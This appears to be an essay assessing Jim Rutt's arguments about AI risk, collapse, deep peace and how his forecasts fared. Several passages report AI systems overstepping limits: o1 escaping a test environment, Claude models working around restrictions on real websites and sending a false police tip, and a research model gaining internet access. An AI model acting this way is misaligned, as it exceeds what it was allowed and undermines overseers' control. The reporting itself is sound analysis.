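AI can speed up much of the work of reform. It can draft a community's rules, keep its accounts, translate for its visitors and compare its results with those of a hundred other communities. Trust is harder to speed up, because people learn whether their neighbours keep promises by living beside them through some bad years. A community that wants to know whether its children will stay also has to wait for them to grow up. Rutt's plan was for small communities to try different rules and copy what worked, which requires waiting for the results. The original Game B group had plenty of ideas but fell apart because its members couldn't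 get along.

National institutions may be slower still. Rutt told Crowe that the American constitution, written for three million people before the country had mined any coal, was inadequate for dealing with AI. He doubted that Americans would replace it in good time, since people usually muddle through and act at the last minute. That habit becomes more dangerous as things speed up, because it works only if people can tell how much time they have left.

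But collapse has slow parts too. Mines and power stations take years to build, and ice sheets take centuries to melt. Anyone who says that trust can't be hurried should also ask which parts of collapse can't be hurried, and Rutt doesn't do this when he halves the 60 years.

### What AI could do for the periphery

Rutt objected that AI would also help people designing alternatives to Game A. He thought Schmachtenberger and Tristan Harris, who campaigns against addictive technology, had underestimated this. Anyone can download an open model and run it without a large company's restrictions, which Rutt called "nanny rails", and without the company watching. Those designing alternatives could therefore use the same tools as Game A's corporations. He wasn't sure what the overall effect would be, but he thought their gains might more than make up for the acceleration of Game A if they quickly became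 good at using AI.

He cited two precedents, saying that the personal computer destroyed every computer company that existed before 1977 except IBM, and that the internet then destroyed the newspaper industry. The first claim is exaggerated, since Hewlett-Packard was selling computers before 1977 and its successors still do, but many of the old firms did disappear.

But the companies from the periphery that beat the old firms at Game A then became part of it. Microsoft and Apple started out as small outsiders and became two of the largest companies in the world. Much of the newspapers' advertising went to Google and Facebook. Rutt half acknowledged this problem elsewhere in the interview, when he said that paying for the internet with advertising was close to the root of most of the evil online.

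He did give one example of AI weakening Game A directly. He expected people to read social media through AI assistants, which would strip out the advertisements. Twitter had been earning only about a dollar a month from each active user, and Reddit about 25 cents, so small subscriptions could replace the lost income. If companies use advertising to manufacture needs, as Rutt believed, people who see less of it should buy less. This might work as long as the assistant's maker doesn't sell advertisers a place in its recommendations.

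Schmachtenberger warned that cheap, widely shared tools also help people who want to do damage. Greenberg raised the same worry with Rutt, who said it didn't trouble him much because nobody could stop the models from spreading. Rutt's point is a good reason to prepare for open models, but it doesn't make them safer.

By 2025 Rutt's co-founder, Jordan Hall, was looking for another way to prevent concentrated control of AI. In The Jim Rutt Show episode *Jordan Hall on AI, the Commons, and the Church* (2025), he and Rutt discussed the choice between state and market control as a false one. The alternative centred on "intimate AI", individual values and a restored commons (resources that a community holds and looks after together).

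### Similar arguments that do not assume collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that access to AI is enough to protect anyone. Economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the ability to bargain, strike or refuse. The losses reinforce one another. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can use their wealth to shape the law.

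Landry had told Rutt something similar about machines doing all the work. Kulveit and colleagues add that this could happen in a civilisation that was otherwise doing well. Even if nature were recovering and everybody owned a capable AI, people might find that no institution needed their consent, which would leave Rutt's periphery with less leverage despite its better tools.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh holds a view closer to Rutt's. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one. In the second kind, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

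Rutt thought AI would bring the shock sooner, while Kasirzadeh worries that society will be weaker when the shock arrives. Her version is easier to accept because it doesn't require believing that the economy was doomed from the start. It is also easier to check than a 60-year countdown, because researchers can study whether countries are getting worse at recovering from cyberattacks, bank failures and epidemics.

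### Military rivalry and deep peace

Even a very successful periphery would have to contend with armies. Rutt noticed this in late 2022, while preparing to present Game B to a possible funder. He made a habit of looking for the best arguments against his own case, and this time he found one he couldn't answer, which was that the link between growth and military strength stops any one country from giving up growth on its own. He compared this to strategy games such as Civilization, in which the other players conquer anyone who falls behind in growth.

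AI makes this worse because the same chips and models serve both the economy and the army. Rutt told Crowe that China would not slow down if the United States did, and that there was unfortunately some truth in the fear of China reaching superintelligence first. On The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger described layered traps. Companies race for profit, and governments hesitate to regulate them because growth pays for armies and alliances, and because each government expects its rivals to carry on regardless.

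Rutt's remedy was deep peace, though he did not know how to achieve it. He based his model for punishing cheats on hunter-gatherers. He said that when a man tried to make himself dictator, they first laughed at him, then ignored him, then exiled him, and killed him if he came back. A small band can do this because the bully has no army, but a nuclear power would still have its missiles after the rest of the world exiled it.

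Something like deep peace exists in places. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, and today neither plans to fight the other. The political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues called such groups of countries "security communities" in 1957. French growth no longer frightens Germans, which is what Rutt wanted. But American protection and a shared fear of the Soviet Union helped bring about this peace, and both countries still arm themselves against outsiders. A worldwide peace would have to form and last without a common enemy.

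Rutt returned to the subject in The Jim Rutt Show's *Worldviews* (2026), released five weeks before he died. His guest was Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who works on the dangers of competition. They used the name Moloch, from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, for multipolar traps in general. One small example was the Instagram filter that improves a person's face. The first people to use it look better than everyone else, but once everyone uses it, nobody has an advantage and they all like their real faces less.

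They discussed the AI race as a trap with three interlocked layers, and an opposite danger, centralised authoritarian control, which they called Norma. Each danger can worsen the other, because people who fear an uncontrolled race may accept a very powerful authority to stop it, and rivals who fear that authority have a reason to race harder. Schmachtenberger had described much the same choice in 2023, between catastrophe and dystopia, and had called for a third possibility, though he couldn't say much about what it would look like.

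Rutt and Boeree discussed two more concrete suggestions. One was the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. The successful ones tended to monitor one another's use and to punish cheats lightly at first, then more heavily. Rutt had proposed something similar for deep peace, although Ostrom's villagers could check the pasture in person.

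The other was the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. A government might use one to prove that a data centre had stayed within an agreed limit, without showing what the computers were working on. That would be far easier to accept than Rutt's earlier demand that governments keep no secrets. But the proof would cover only data centres the government had declared, so inspectors would still have to look for others.

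## From three risks to nine, and how his forecasts fared

Rutt kept adding to his list. In the June 2023 interview, Clearer Thinking's *Episode 160*, Spencer Greenberg asked about his five types of AI risk, and Rutt replied that he now had six. Three were the groups he had set out with Landry. The others were that people would lose abilities as they handed decisions over to machines, that data centres and chip factories would gradually take over living space, and that people would live further from reality.

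The worries about abilities and living space came from Landry, though Rutt wasn't sure he believed the one about living space. The worry about reality came out of talks with Schmachtenberger. Somebody who follows the news through an AI assistant reads a machine's summary of other people's posts, which adds a layer between them and the events. Language models could also fill virtual worlds easily, since a person could type a sentence and get a castle with a Bugatti outside. Rutt blamed part of modern alienation on layers like these, and he expected the problem to be severe and to arrive soon. Yet he also offered such AI assistants as his remedy for machine-written junk online. He accepted that they had drawbacks, but he didn't say how people should choose between the junk and the extra layer.

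Greenberg then imagined a company worth $100 trillion that did most of the world's thinking. Rutt at first doubted that one company would win, because AI would let a founder and one or two colleagues build a substantial business. Then he thought of hedge funds, which build their own technology. If a firm like that was the first to learn how to write films and books better than people, it might dominate the field. He added this as a seventh risk.

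By March 2024, when Vance Crowe interviewed him, living space, distance from reality and the single dominant company had all dropped off the list. He described these eight risks in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 231*:

| Risk | Rutt's example | On the 2023 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A system running a paperclip factory turns the Earth into paperclips | Yes |
| Misuse of narrow AI | A fake finance chief on a video call orders a $5 million transfer | Yes |
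| Low-quality machine-made content | Recipe pages that never get to the recipe | No |
| Job loss and inequality | People who work with words gain on people who work with their hands | No |
| Lost human capacity | People who never write an outline forget how to break down an idea | Yes |
| Epistemic decay (people can no longer tell what is true) | Disinformation changes how people think about vaccines | No |
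| Weak governance | Politicians baffled by social media have to regulate superintelligence | No |
| Faster Game A | Software gets cheaper to write, so companies automate more | Yes |

Rutt told Crowe that he actually had nine risks, because he had added one without renumbering, but he never said which. It may have been the arms race between the United States and China or the loss of meaning in work that AI has broken into small steps, since he discussed both.

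### Which of the additions were new

The longer list mixes causes with their effects. Suppose a government uses a language model to flood another country's social media with false stories. This falls under misuse, low-quality content and epistemic decay on Rutt's list, so going from three entries to nine doesn't mean the danger has tripled.

Job loss is mostly an effect of faster Game A. Rutt's example was commercial artists, who are caught in a multipolar trap because they have to adopt image generators or lose customers to the artists who do. Weak governance makes every other danger harder to deal with, but it isn't really a danger of AI, since Congress was struggling with social media before ChatGPT existed. Rutt saw very little hope of handling the other dangers without fixing governance, and one option he raised was to let AI write the laws. Crowe objected that this would hand power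 to the thing they were worried about. Rutt hoped it wouldn't be necessary but thought it might be.

Losing abilities is the only real addition, because it can happen without a villain or a competitor. Crowe once went a month without satellite navigation and couldn't find anything in a town where he had lived for five years. Rutt gave a better example, the calculator. He said people who can't multiply in their heads also lose the ability to judge whether a number is roughly the right size, and may not notice the loss.

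These are anecdotes, and research hasn't settled the question. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers that found only 52 studies able to test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or set practice than when it did the work for them, which fits Rutt's worry, but neither use helped consistently.

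Rutt called machine-written junk the "flood of sludge" and compared it to spam, which nearly ruined email in the mid-1990s until statistical filters improved. He thought AI assistants could filter the whole internet in the same way. If they let through only 1% of the junk, each junk page earns about a hundredth as much from advertising, and many pages stop being worth making. But language models also make junk cheaper to write, and if a page costs a hundredth as much, its maker breaks even again. Rutt expected this contest between filters and junk makers to go on indefinitely.

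He ranked epistemic decay, combined with outdated governance, as the most likely cause of a major failure. He thought disinformation could leave people unable to judge reasonably where their society was going, while a constitution from 1787 made it hard to act on any judgement they did make. He offered thin evidence, saying that society felt as if it was getting worse at doing things and that the change in attitudes to vaccines during the Covid pandemic would have been impossible before the internet. The vaccine claim is doubtful, since large crowds protested against compulsory smallpox vaccination in Leicester in 1885. The ranking is still sensible, because people who can't agree on facts will also handle misuse, job losses and superintelligence badly.

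### The argument with Nate Soares

In 2025, Rutt interviewed Nate Soares on *EP 327*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Rutt had signed the 2023 statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He took the danger very seriously but disagreed with Soares about what to do.

Soares starts with how developers make modern AI. They write a program that adjusts trillions of numbers until the machine's output fits its training data. Nobody writes the behaviour itself, so when a model threatens a journalist, nobody can find a faulty line of code and fix it. He also argues that training a system to pursue a goal doesn't guarantee that it will have that goal. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and they developed a taste for rich food and sex because those used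 to help. People later invented Oreos and contraception, which let them satisfy those tastes without helping to pass on their genes. A much smarter AI might likewise pursue tastes it picked up in training instead of what its makers wanted.

Soares used "wanting" to mean only a pattern of behaviour. The chess computer Deep Blue had no feelings about its queen, but it defended it persistently, and opponents had to plan for that. He thought AI would need more of this persistence to complete long tasks. OpenAI's o1 model had shown some of it in a security test. The server it was supposed to break into wasn't running, so o1 got out of the test environment and started the server with a command to output the data.

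Rutt suggested that language models might only be repeating what people have written about not wanting to be turned off. Soares replied that predicting text can take more understanding than writing it. A doctor can note how a patient responded to adrenaline just by looking at the patient, but predicting that note requires understanding what adrenaline does. Rutt also argued that in business the goals are in ordinary software around the model, where people can read them. Soares thought this would last only while the models were too weak to work without that software.

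Soares wanted a treaty to ban the race to superintelligence. An international body would monitor specialised AI chips and stop anyone from training larger models, but existing models could keep running. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, because cheap training would be very hard to police. Anyone could keep up to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one place without declaring them.

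Rutt said this would sound like tyranny to many Americans. Soares answered that governments already stop people from enriching uranium in their basements, and hardly anyone feels oppressed by that. Rutt's main objection was that companies were racing for money and states for power. He thought these two traps made a ban so unlikely that campaigning for it would draw attention away from nearer dangers, such as someone using AI to design a virus. Soares said politicians who notice how powerful AI can be tend to worry about both kinds of danger. He also thought people who would welcome a ban should say so first and then offer a fallback.

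Rutt proposed a "priesthood of the power supply", a more serious version of a religion that feared electrons, which he had joked about with Landry in 2023. Its members would supervise every facility able to generate a megawatt or more, and the power going into any site with more than eight H100s. If they thought somebody was doing something dangerous, they could cut a data centre's network connections and then, if necessary, the electricity of a region or the whole world. The advantage over a ban is that countries could keep competing until something went wrong. But they would have to let somebody else shut off their power grids, which no government that fears war is likely to accept. The proposal also uses the same eight-chip threshold as the treaty.

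Earlier in the interview, Rutt recalled working out with Goertzel, around 2015, that a symbolic AI might reach human level on about a thousand ordinary processor cores, using less than a megawatt. Another weakness, then, is that the priests would have no reason to look at a machine like that. Soares's treaty could address it only by restricting the research.

OpenAI has since built a small version of the switch. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. One company can arrange this on its own computers much more easily than rival governments can on a power grid.

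Rutt's view of superintelligence had shifted a little. In 2023 he had put the chance of a fast takeoff directly from a language model at zero. In 2025 he would still have bet against it, but with less certainty. He now saw a possible route to superintelligence, which he called a "keyhole". Language models wrote software well even though nobody had designed them to, and in August 2025 he found that the best two could reason about scientific theory like a middling doctoral student. He thought that if they reached the level of an assistant professor, they might discover a new AI design that could do what they couldn't.

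### His forecasts about what AI would be able to do

Rutt's forecasts about capability were mostly too cautious. In March 2024 he told Crowe that AGI was 10 to 20 years away, or between 2034 and 2044. Professional forecasters have been moving towards much earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The project's next update shortened the dates slightly again.

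*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reported that all the group's authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, Rutt's earliest date was about six years too late, but theirs is also a forecast, so his hasn't failed yet. Rutt also liked a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A system that outthinks every scientist might still fail that test.

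He was further off about agency, a system's capacity to act towards goals. In March 2023, he suggested to Landry on The Jim Rutt Show that it might be "nonsensical" to fear GPT-6 rising up and being bad, as long as the models stayed simple networks with no added systems for planning. GPT-6 now exists, and developers have added planning, memory and tools, so his condition didn't hold.

Landry had replied that agency can start from somebody else's instruction. If an adult steers a child towards mathematics, the child may spend a lifetime winning competitions, and nobody would say that person lacks agency. By the same reasoning, a model that keeps finding ways to carry out an instruction can cause trouble whether or not the goal is its own.

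Anthropic described this kind of trouble in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the incidents don't resemble an uprising, but language models did act in ways that Rutt had thought unlikely. The false tip also doesn't clearly fit any risk on his list, because nobody was misusing the model and it was far from superintelligent.

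AI has begun to speed up its own development, though far more slowly than in the six-hour scenario. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. No fast takeoff has happened, so Rutt's zero has not been proved wrong, but it now looks far too confident. His keyhole looks better, except that the models have so far helped to improve language models instead of finding a replacement for them.

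In another forecast, Rutt told Landry on The Jim Rutt Show that computers would match the raw processing power of a human brain by 2027 or 2028. This is nearly impossible to judge because estimates of the brain's processing power differ by factors of thousands. Rutt also said that raw power was not the same as human ability.

### His forecasts about how AI would spread

Rutt's best forecast was of how far open models would trail closed ones. Greenberg guessed in 2023 that the leading closed models would stay between six months and two years ahead, and Rutt chose six months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open model about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones, and the best American open model about six months behind. Rutt's dates for particular models were less accurate. He expected an open model to match GPT-5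 by about the end of 2024, but GPT-5 didn't appear until August 2025. He also expected developers to publish the training text, but most release only the finished network.

The small gap supports his view that a pause would be futile. On Clearer Thinking he compared the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause, to a mouse urinating on a bulldozer. He said the methods were public and one rich cryptocurrency investor could pay for a model. Nobody paused that year, but OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. When frontier training resumed, it ran without live internet access. So a pause can be useful when a company needs time to fix a particular fault.

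Those eleven days used up about an eighth of a three-month lead. The six-month pause in the letter would be twice as long as that lead and would eliminate it unless the other developers stopped too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 people building AI, including senior employees of all the major Western laboratories, had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

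Rutt was mostly wrong about personal information agents. He first predicted that within 90 days early adopters would refuse to use any online platform that their AI assistant couldn't read for them, and then that assistants would become the normal way of going online within about two years. By mid-2025 most people were still scrolling through their feeds themselves, advertisements included. The platforms had little reason to help, since they would lose income if assistants removed the advertisements. OpenAI alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), but people mainly ask chatbots questions or give them work, and few use them to filter Facebook. Rutt was much more accurate in predicting that every important search engine would offer a language model within a year. Bing already had one, and Google added AI summaries for American users in May 2024.

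He also told Crowe that the 2024 US presidential election might go to whichever side was better at personalised AI propaganda. Nobody can really tell whether he was right. Donald Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by about 230,000 votes in total, and losing all three would have reversed the result, so a fairly small amount of persuasion could have mattered. But there is no good evidence that AI messages swayed that many people. Voters may since have become easier to reach through the questions they ask chatbots themselves. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that, before the 2026 midterms, 21% of adults had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue or planned to.

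Rutt may have been wrong about which workers AI would favor. He thought it would probably increase the advantage of educated people who work with words over people who work with their hands. But *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reports that American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers behind those figures named AI only as a possible cause, and the figures don't cover pay.

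His claim that all the world's data centres would probably fit into 1,000 square miles has held up. The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about twice as much as now, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). That is an average of 114 gigawatts. Even at a generous four square miles per gigawatt, they would cover less than 500 square miles.

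Area is a poor measure of the strain on power grids, though, and the agency expects delays in grid connections to limit growth. Rutt had suggested capping each person's energy use at about 4,000 watts, roughly the level in Portugal. In 2030 data centres would use about 13 of those watts per person. If their use kept doubling every five years, they would use all 4,000 by about 2070.
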